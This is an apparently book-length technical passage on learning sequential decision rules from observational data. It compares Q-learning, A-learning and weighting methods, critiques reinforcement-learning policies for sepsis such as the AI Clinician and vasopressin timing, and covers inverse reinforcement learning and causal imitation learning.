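Wang and Tom compared the methods on simulated patients with HIV. The best regime was to treat patients at the first decision if their CD4 count was below 250 and at the second if it was below 360. The table gives average estimates from 1,000 data sets of 1,000 patients each, with standard deviations in brackets.

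| Method | First threshold (true value 250) | Second threshold (true value 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 199 (16) | 319 (13) |
| A-learning | 249 (9) | 359 (9) |
| Weighted search | 260 (79) | 390 (62) |
| Doubly robust search | 240 (61) | 362 (20) |

A-learning had an advantage here because its contrasts and propensities were correct, while Q-learning's outcome models were wrong. In a second simulation, with three decisions and more complicated rules, the contrasts were wrong too. A-learning chose the right treatment at all three decisions for 71% of patients, and Q-learning for 66%. A causal tree, which sorts patients into groups and estimates a separate effect for each, did so for 75%. Doubly robust search had to find at least six thresholds and gave unreliable results.

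A wrong threshold doesn't always do much harm. Schulte and colleagues ran a similar HIV simulation in which Q-learning put the first threshold at 199.7 instead of 250. Its regime still achieved an average final CD4 count of 1,117, compared with 1,120 for the best regime. Only 4.4% of patients missed early treatment they should have had, and most were close enough to the threshold that treatment would have helped them little. In a different simulation, Q-learning with a badly wrong outcome model lost about 10% of the achievable value. When all the models were correct, Q-learning gave more precise estimates than A-learning, though the two methods' regimes were about equally good.

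### When two options are nearly tied

When two options are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm, but the near-tie makes the result's uncertainty hard to estimate. Suppose the penalty for intervening is 0.05 instead of 0.10. For a calm complaint, stepping in and staying out are then both worth exactly 0.90. In any real log, one of them will look slightly better by chance, and backward induction will pick that one and use its estimate to evaluate the early decision. The estimated value of a calm complaint is therefore too high on average, and this error carries over into the evaluation of the early decision. With the 1,200 calm complaints in the log, the value of a calm complaint is overestimated by about 0.7 percentage points, and with a tenth as many it would be overestimated by about 2.2.

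More data reduces the error, but the usual margin of error shrinks at the same rate, so the error doesn't become negligible by comparison. An ordinary 95% confidence interval may therefore contain the true value more or less than 95% of the time. If one option is clearly better, the analyst will almost always pick it and the problem disappears. But the analyst doesn't know beforehand for which histories the options are nearly tied.

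Rawat lists several remedies. Adaptive confidence intervals allow for possible ties, and a modified bootstrap repeats the analysis on random samples smaller than the original data. The analyst can also learn the regime from one part of the log and estimate its value on the rest. The resulting estimate is valid for that regime, but it doesn't show whether a better one exists.

### The same recursion in reinforcement learning

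Reinforcement learning researchers know backward induction as the Bellman equation, their standard method for finding a good policy. Rawat proves that g-computation and reinforcement learning with a fixed number of steps perform the same calculation when the full history is treated as the state, each intervention as an action and the final outcome as a reward at the end. The two methods give every regime the same value if consistency, exchangeability and positivity hold and one case's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. They also agree on the best regime, as long as every possible action had some chance of being chosen after every history.

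The proof applies the argument behind the g-formula to one decision at a time, starting with the last. In a small simulated version of the home-visiting programme, both methods gave the best regime a value of 3.5820.

G-computation and Q-learning can still differ in practice because they estimate the recursion differently. Using data from 10,000 simulated families, g-computation found the best regime, and an incremental form of Q-learning common in reinforcement learning found one with 99.7% of the best regime's value. A simple regression of outcomes on the number of visits, which did not adjust for the families' needs, made visits look harmful. The resulting rule of no visits achieved only 81% of the best regime's value.

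Reinforcement learning usually adds the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. This lets an algorithm pool cases that reached the same state by different routes. The assumption is true in the complaints example, where early help affects the resolution only through escalation. When it is false, a policy that relies on it can perform much worse. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a process in which a coin toss determines the first state, and the outcome is good only if the second action differs from that state. A policy that uses the first state to choose the second action always succeeds, but one that uses only the current state succeeds half the time.

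Reinforcement learning often relies on exchangeability without stating it, and the Markov assumption doesn't imply it. Exchangeability holds when an agent collects its own data, because its choices depend only on information it can record. It may fail in a log of human decisions, since people may have acted on information the log doesn't contain. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a process with two states and two actions in which the logged data satisfy the Markov assumption, but the logged frequencies don't match what would happen if an agent chose the actions itself. A policy learned from those frequencies takes the wrong action in both states, however large the log.

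### Randomising every decision

In a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), researchers assign an intervention at random at each decision point, with probabilities that can depend on the recorded history. This gives human decisions the same advantage as the agent's. Exchangeability holds by design, as does positivity for every option in the trial. The propensities are also known, so A-learning and weighting can't fail because of a wrong propensity model. Consistency still requires each option to mean the same thing from case to case, and dropout can make the remaining groups incomparable.

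Rawat summarises an analysis of one such trial, which enrolled 155 children with ADHD. The children first received either low-dose medication or behavioural therapy. From two months onwards, the researchers randomly assigned those who weren't responding either to more of the same treatment or to both treatments together. The analysis covered 138 children, 81 of whom went through this second randomisation. The outcome was a teacher's rating of how well the child was doing after 32 weeks.

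The rule learned with Q-learning was to start with medication for children who had taken it before and with behavioural therapy for the others. If a child didn't respond, the rule was to intensify the treatment if the child had kept to it and to add the alternative if not. Only the recommendation to add the alternative had clear support. For children who hadn't kept to their treatment, the two 90% intervals for the effect of intensifying it rather than adding the alternative ran from −2.21 to −0.57 and from −2.51 to −0.60. All the intervals for the first decision and for children who had kept to their treatment included zero. Randomisation had removed the confounding, but the trial was too small to show which option was better for most of the choices.

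A trial can also randomise some decisions but not others. STAR\*D, a trial of treatments for depression with 4,041 patients, let those who hadn't improved state a preference for switching drugs or adding another treatment, then randomly assigned a specific option of that type. Schulte and colleagues used its data to learn when patients should switch and when they should add a treatment. Patients made that choice with their doctors, so the data on it are observational and exchangeability is again only an assumption.

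In the complaints log, a coin toss already decides who gets early help, which is half of what a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) would need. The company could also toss a coin for late help, at least for escalated complaints. It would then step in on 50% of them instead of 80%, and resolve 9 fewer out of every 100.

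## What happened when these methods were tried on intensive-care records?

Hospitals rarely assign treatment at random, but intensive-care units record it in great detail. Since at least 2017, researchers have used these records to learn treatment rules for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They adjust both many times a day according to the patient's condition, which earlier doses have already changed. Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two, so similar patients receive different doses and a learning algorithm can compare their outcomes.

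### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a policy that recommends doses of both treatments. They learned it from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units. The method had five steps:

1. Divide up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour steps, described by 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
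2. Sort the patients' conditions into 750 states with a clustering algorithm.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, one of them zero, which gives 25 combinations.
4. Count how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and find the combination with the highest expected reward in each state, assuming the best choices afterwards.

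The researchers did this 500 times with different clusterings. They estimated each policy's value on Boston patients held back from training, using self-normalised importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit. In the other hospitals, its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Under this policy, patients would have spent 30% of the time on vasopressors instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those recommended.

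The estimated value of 84.5, on a scale from −100 to +100, corresponds to a mortality of about 8% at most, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. For the estimate to be right, different doses of two existing treatments would have had to prevent about half of these deaths.

When preparing the data, Komorowski and colleagues removed patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. They counted treatment as withdrawn if a patient had come off vasopressors by the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours. Patients who came off the drugs and survived stayed in the data. If some of the removed patients died because their vasopressors were stopped too soon, excluding those deaths could have made low doses look safer.

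### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues applied a similar method to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal worked on both studies. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24.

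Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway because they were so ill. The algorithm rated withholding aggressive treatment above giving it, because the records contained many deaths after such treatment and almost no examples of what happens without it.

Suppose that 60% of the treated patients in some state die. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, treatment has an average value of −20. If the algorithm starts every untried option at a neutral value of zero, giving no treatment looks better. A few untreated cases can be just as misleading. If two patients in that state went untreated and each had a 10% chance of survival, there is a 19% chance that at least one survived. The recorded survival rate would then be 50% or 100% without treatment, against 40% with it. In a model with hundreds of states, some will have misleading rates like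 these by chance, and an algorithm that takes the best-looking option in every state will recommend options that look best only because of chance.

Limiting the algorithm's treatment options caused a different error. When Gottesman and colleagues let it decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

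The policies were unstable too. With 100 states, rerunning the clustering from a different random starting point produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

### How an evaluation can approve a harmful policy

Gottesman and colleagues then tested whether off-policy evaluation would detect such errors. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data had received exactly what the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. These patients' stays lasted 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

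One of the importance-sampling estimators gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. To evaluate that policy, the estimator could use only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these were less ill than the rest. Patients who would have died without treatment didn't count against the policy, because doctors had treated them.

The complaints log can produce the same error. Suppose the supervisor had stepped in late on every escalated complaint, with the same resolution rates as before. The log would show 78.6% of complaints resolved. Only 320 complaints, all calm, would have received no help, and 288 of those would have been resolved, so a self-normalised estimate for never stepping in would be 90%. The correct figure is still 54%. The problem is visible in the weights, which should add up to about 2,000 but add up to only 800, because the 60% of complaints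 that would escalate have no counterpart among those left alone. Self-normalising divides by the 800 and so hides the gap.

Evaluating the learned policy with a model of the patients went wrong in another way. On the study's scale, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50 for stays of ordinary length. The model's estimates for the learned policy reached 70, as if every patient survived and also left intensive care much sooner.

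A simpler check, common in this field, plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot for the learned policy was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero, but Gottesman and colleagues got much the same shape for a random policy and for never treating. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so large gaps go with high mortality almost whatever the policy recommends. The AI Clinician's result that mortality was lowest when the doses matched comes from this kind of comparison, so it adds little support for the policy.

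### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) built their own version of the Artificial Intelligence Clinician from the records of 5,366 Boston patients, using 1-hour steps. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, stressing that their own system was a proof of concept and not ready for clinical use.

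The most important criticism concerned the original paper's finding that, in most of the 500 models, giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs used only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate didn't have this bias, because the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

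This defence is incomplete, because the estimate for the AI Clinician also depends mainly on patients who happened to receive what it recommended, and the policy's average dose doesn't show how ill those patients were. The researchers gave the other treatments a combined probability of 1%, so a patient whose treatment didn't match still had some weight. But that 1% was split among 24 alternatives, so a mismatch counts about 2,400 times less than a match if doctors chose the two treatments equally often. A patient with several mismatches has almost no weight in the estimate.

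Jeter and colleagues also objected that deaths after difficult treatment decisions counted against the doctors but hardly against the policy. Their account is partly mistaken because it treats importance sampling as part of the training. Komorowski and colleagues used it only to choose among finished policies and evaluate them. The reply was that little can be inferred when the policy and the doctors disagree, whoever was right. This is true, but using the policy would change a patient's treatment only when they disagree.

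The reply also cited a safeguard against untried treatments, which leaves the AI Clinician less exposed to the minimal-treatment failure than a policy without one. Doctors had given the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

When Jeter and colleagues asked how well the state-transition model fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues reported a simulation of 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own policy. It predicted mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and an average stay of 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This is a natural-course check, so it doesn't test how well the model predicts outcomes under different treatment.

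The criticism of the 4-hour steps is well founded. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one step. The log would show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor. The recorded state is partly a result of the treatment it is supposed to explain, so adjusting for it doesn't remove confounding. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

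Jeter and colleagues had less success with the example of a patient whose blood pressure was too low for hours while their version of the policy recommended nothing. One patient can't establish a pattern, and the policy was not the original one. The remaining disputes were mixed:

| Criticism | Reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores blood pressure and other short-term signs | Treatments that improve such signs can worsen survival | The reply is convincing, although a single reward at the end makes evaluation harder |
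| Two thirds of patients never received vasopressors, so they didn't need the policy | Knowing when not to start a drug is one of the hardest decisions | The reply is right; Jeter and colleagues kept only patients who had received both treatments, which removes much of this decision |
| The second database appears to have an absurd sepsis rate of 83.5% | The rate is about 10.4% once patients without signs of infection are included | The reply is right |
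| Giving less fluid than recommended went with higher mortality in Boston but not elsewhere | Evidence on fluids is uncertain, and the plot counts a litre too much followed by a litre too little as a match | The plot can't validate the policy |
| Charts of influential variables don't explain individual recommendations | They were meant to describe the policy as a whole | Both sides agree on the limitation |

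The criticisms that are still valid remove most of the reason to believe that the AI Clinician would do better than doctors, though they don't prove that it would harm patients.

### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision. In septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, doctors usually give the vasopressor norepinephrine first and can then add a second one, vasopressin. The only choice in the study, made each hour for up to 120 hours, was whether to start vasopressin. The researchers learned a rule for this choice from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US.

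The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. Over many hours, small rewards could outweigh a death. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the reward also favours the drug for an effect that may not save lives. However, the rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions even when Kalimouttou and colleagues looked only at mortality.

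The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients from other hospitals, compared with 31% for the doctors. It would also have started at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule's total reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. Among the 628 California patients alone, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

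The study's best-known result comes from a separate analysis of the 10,217 patients from other hospitals. For each hour, the researchers recorded whether the doctors had done what the rule recommended, and they used inverse probability weighting to adjust for the patient's recorded condition. Agreement with the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This result compares hours in which the doctors' decisions matched the rule with hours in which they didn't, so it doesn't estimate what would happen if hospitals adopted the rule. Among patients for whom the rule recommended starting vasopressin and doctors did start it, the recommended and actual starts fell in the same hour for only 14%.

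The result also depended on how the researchers set up the analysis:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Adding features of the hospital and unit, in one health system | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Giving later rewards less weight (discount factor 0.95 instead of 0.99) | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Using 2-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
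| Weighting all parts of the reward equally | Not statistically significant |

The estimates in the second and third rows still suggest a benefit, but each interval is also consistent with no effect. The log is not enough to determine whether steps should be one hour or two hours long.

### How much hidden confounding would explain the result?

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46. An E-value measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for an entire association. If R is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1, then

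E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

Because death was common among these patients, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio. A standard approximation of the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, so R is 1/0.90 = 1.11 and E is 1.46. For the upper end of the interval, 0.91, E is 1.27.

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole result if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by risk ratios of 1.46, beyond everything the analysis adjusted for. Risk ratios of 1.27 could be enough to make the interval include no effect. In the complaints log, escalation has far stronger links than these. It is about five times as common among complaints with late help as among those without, and escalated complaints without late help go unresolved seven times as often as calm ones.

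An E-value doesn't show whether such a factor exists, so judging that takes medical knowledge. The vasopressin data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Murray and colleagues add that the study lacked data on antibiotic treatment and bacterial culture results, and conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the result.

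The researchers also ran two tests in which they expected to find no association. In the first, they checked whether agreement with the learned rule predicted deaths in odd rather than even hours. The odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94–1.44). This test would probably miss confounding by severity, because being sicker shouldn't make a patient more likely to die in an odd hour than an even one. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with one that always started vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94–1.30).

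Murray and colleagues cite a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Those trials tested whether to give the drug, not when to start it, so a well-timed start could still help more. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a Society of Critical Care Medicine article about another observational study, advises that the severity of shock drives outcomes rather than arbitrary time limits.

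### What conservative learning can't remove

Newer algorithms are designed to prevent the minimal-treatment failure. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, so untried options are not rated highly by default. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method to learn a policy for daily steroid doses from 3,070 patients, then tested it on 372 from another database. They write that the method cannot remove "treatment-selection bias, residual confounding, or measurement error", and that the policy should not be read as a causal treatment rule.

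In the complaints log, late help would again look harmful if the company hadn't recorded escalation. A conservative algorithm wouldn't correct this error, because both options would be common in the data. The error comes from a failure of exchangeability, whereas conservatism addresses a lack of positivity.

The steroid study has the same weakness and others. Its policy gave steroids to fewer patients than doctors did, but the study excluded everyone without a record of receiving steroids, so its data can't show how patients do if they never get them. The estimated values are also hard to interpret. In the main database, where 38.6% of patients died, the policy scored 1.94 and the doctors 1.84. Survival added 1 point, death subtracted 1, and improvements in organ failure and blood sugar could add at most 0.15 per day for seven days. With that mortality, the doctors' patients could have averaged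 at most about 1.28, so either the scale differs from the one described or the estimates are too high.

### Evidence from trials

None of these studies reports a trial in which doctors followed a learned policy at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the vasopressin team planned to use its model in real clinical settings. In March 2026, Murray and colleagues noted that the team's study, like most work on AI in critical care, included no prospective use. In August, Zhang and colleagues still called for prospective trials of their own policy.

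Randomised trials have begun to test the general strategies that the learned policies favour. ARISE FLUIDS randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either restricted fluids with early vasopressors or more fluids with later vasopressors, according to the abstract in St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*. The first strategy resembles the AI Clinician's average advice. Doctors commenting on the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal describe nearly identical outcomes in the two groups and no difference in mortality at 90 days. The trial didn't test doses tailored to each patient, so it doesn't refute the AI Clinician, but it also doesn't support the idea that shifting from fluids to vasopressors prevents many deaths.

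A second trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), compares two strategies for when to add vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between the strategies each month, with the starting strategy chosen at random. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and under the other they wait until it reaches 0.4. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and the protocol, published that November, contains no results.

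At its planned size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. The odds ratio of 0.81 from the vasopressin study would lower mortality only to about 28.5%, so the trial could miss a benefit that large. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but not whether the learned rule picks the right hour for each patient.

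## Can the interventions themselves show what people value?

Interventions are evidence of what people value, though the methods so far treat them only as a source of error to remove. The researchers who learned sepsis policies decided how many points to subtract for a death. They could instead have tried to infer that number from the doses doctors chose.

### Reading a reward from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to find a reward that would explain observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the actions that earn the most of a given reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the inverse method. Researchers inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and used the result to recommend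 better routes.

People don't always pick the best option, so the usual model allows for mistakes. It puts the probability that a person in state s chooses action a at

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where Q(s, a) is the value the person expects from a, including everything that follows, and τ measures how erratic the person is. With two options, this is the S-shaped function from the preference model. It follows that

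τ × log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

so how often a person chooses each action reveals differences in value, but not the values themselves.

In the complaints log, the supervisor steps in late on 80% of escalated complaints, where her help adds 0.30 to the chance of resolution, and on 20% of calm ones, where it adds 0.05. If she knows these gains and usually steps in only when it is worth the trouble, stepping in must cost her between 0.05 and 0.30 of what a resolved complaint is worth. The choice model gives an exact figure for the cost c:

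0.30 − c = τ × log 4 and 0.05 − c = −τ × log 4,

so c = 0.175 and τ = 0.09. The range requires only that she mostly makes the better choice, but the exact figure also depends on the assumed shape of her mistakes.

We can't learn anything about her values from her early interventions, because a coin toss decided them. Randomisation makes an intervention's effects easy to measure, but it removes the choice that would have shown whether anyone thought the intervention was worthwhile.

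### Values and beliefs together

The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows how much her help achieves. Suppose she believes the gains are twice as large, 0.60 and 0.10. The same behaviour then implies a cost of 0.35, and we can't tell the two cases apart from her choices. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust also describe a study that instead treated the reward as known, since professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, and inferred what the players believed about their serves.

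A learner with wrong effect estimates makes a similar mistake. If it estimates the gains at half their true size, it will put the supervisor's cost at about 0.09. If it uses the raw comparison from the log, in which late help seems to lower the resolution rate by 12 percentage points, it can explain her behaviour only by assuming that she enjoys stepping in or wants complaints to fail. A learner therefore has to correct for confounding before it can infer values from interventions.

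Learning values from interventions also requires a realistic model of when people step in. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots, assumes that a person is more likely to take over when their own action would be much better than what the robot is expected to do. The user study in *Q-OIL* doesn't fit this model. People stepped in when the robot stalled, and its latest action, measured against a reference policy trained on the task, was about as good when they took over as when they didn't. A learner that treats each takeover as a judgment of the last action will therefore often penalize the wrong action.

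The participants' corrections were also worse than their demonstrations of the whole task. In the states where people had intervened, the robot's final policy generally chose actions at least as good as theirs, sometimes because it had found a different solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. A takeover is therefore better evidence that something was going wrong than that the person's next movement was right.

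### A world that people have already arranged

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a learner can infer something about what people value even when it sees only the result of their actions. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a fragile vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it. The robot can infer that she doesn't want it broken.

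Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward that makes the present state s_0 most likely:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past, s_0 | θ).

Here θ is a set of weights on features such as the number of broken vases, and the sum runs over every sequence of events that could have led to s_0. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at Alice's weights and use the choice model to calculate how she would behave.
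2. Calculate how likely each possible past is, given that behaviour and the present state.
3. Adjust the weights to make the present state more likely, and repeat.
4. Add the inferred reward to the reward for the robot's instructions, and plan the robot's actions.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds designed to show its strengths and limits. They compared it with a robot that only followed instructions and two robots that avoided side effects. One penalised any change to the recorded features, and the other penalised actions that made future states unreachable.

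| Task | Instructions only | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no instructions, after seeing two in a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train running by using up a battery, without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
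| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised change broke the toy train to stop it from moving. In RLSP's model, the train moves by itself, so RLSP didn't treat the train's position as something Alice had chosen. In the last task, the model specified where Alice had started and that she had no reason to go near the vase. The intact vase was therefore not evidence of her wishes, and the RLSP robot broke it.

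RLSP avoided that vase when Shah and colleagues didn't tell it where Alice had started. Some of her possible routes would have led through the vase, so the fact that it was intact suggested that she cared about it. If RLSP assumed that Alice had been active for too short a time, it couldn't tell what she wanted. If it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks, since someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps probably doesn't care much about apples.

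The algorithm also needs hand-made features and a correct model of how the world works. Without such a model, it couldn't separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Likewise, a 76.2% resolution rate in the complaints log is evidence that someone worked to resolve complaints only if the learner knows that the rate would have been 54% without help. Even with a perfect model, the algorithm would miss some preferences. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they value it.

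Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated robots by learning the features and training models that simulate backwards in time from the present state. From one snapshot of a two-legged robot balancing on its front leg, their algorithm learned to balance fairly well. It did less well at running backwards, scoring 5,730 from one snapshot, compared with 12,443 for a simpler method that rewarded resemblance to the snapshot. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a messy room may only mean its owner is too busy to clean it, and that several people with different aims usually shape the same surroundings.

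### When the expert saw more than the learner

The supervisor's choices make sense because she can see which complaints have escalated. Suppose the log doesn't record escalation, and a new system imitates her by stepping in late as often as she did after each early choice. The system gives the same amount of help but can't direct it to the escalated complaints, so it resolves 73.2% of complaints instead of 76.2%.

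The loss can be much larger. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drones that film motorway traffic to collect examples of good driving. The drones record positions and speeds but not the tail lights of the car in front, which drivers use to decide whether to accelerate. In a simple numerical version, the driver always makes the right choice and scores 1. A learner that copies how often drivers accelerated in each recorded situation scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

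Learning a reward first doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the driver hears a car horn that the drone doesn't record. The driver always chooses correctly, so both actions appear to have worked perfectly in every recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore assigns both actions the same reward, and the resulting policy again scores 0.5.

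Missing data can also make good decisions look like mistakes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data leave out blood pressure, then under the standard method B may appear better for everyone, and the doctors may appear to choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal. They fit one reward for all patients, then find the smallest adjustments for individual patients that would make the recorded decisions look right. Large adjustments suggest that important information is missing, but they don't show what it is, and they would also appear if the doctors really were making mistakes.

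Zhang and colleagues prove that, given a diagram of what influences what, copying is safe if the learner can observe a set of features that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. No such set exists in the tail-light example, because the light influences both the driver's decision and whether that decision is right. If it influenced only the decision, copying would work. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues prove that no policy learned from the demonstrations is guaranteed to match the expert when hidden factors link the expert's actions to both the next state and the reward. They also provide algorithms for cases where hidden factors link the actions to only one of these.

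Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, apply these ideas to longer tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot moves through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. During training, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns, so an ordinary learner relies on it and runs into walls when the wind changes. Across all the tasks, methods that ignored confounding almost never succeeded, while two new methods that left out misleading variables averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. The learner needs causal knowledge to decide which variables to leave out, and the recorded actions don't supply it.

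*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. Its method uses earlier parts of each demonstration as a source of variation unrelated to this noise. The method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

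### What perfect data leave undetermined

Even if the learner sees everything the expert saw and has unlimited data, many rewards will explain the behaviour equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest cases: a constant reward makes every action optimal, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. This is why the supervisor's cost has meaning only relative to the value of a resolved complaint.

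A less obvious ambiguity remains even when the scale is fixed. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows and β is the weight on the next step's reward. The new reward pays a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, so it doesn't change which actions are best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that under the usual choice model, with p and β known, this is the only remaining ambiguity.

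Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so the choice of reward matters when a learner uses it somewhere new. An extreme example is the reward log π(a | s), which gives more points to whatever people did more often. It fits the supervisor's choices perfectly, but a new system using it would keep stepping in on 80% of escalated complaints even if stepping in no longer helped.

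The supervisor's choices leave a similar gap. Suppose the company dislikes making customers angry, even when their complaints are eventually resolved. By the time a complaint has escalated, that harm is the same whether or not she steps in, so it doesn't affect her decision. Her choices therefore can't show how much effort an assistant should put into keeping customers calm for its own sake.

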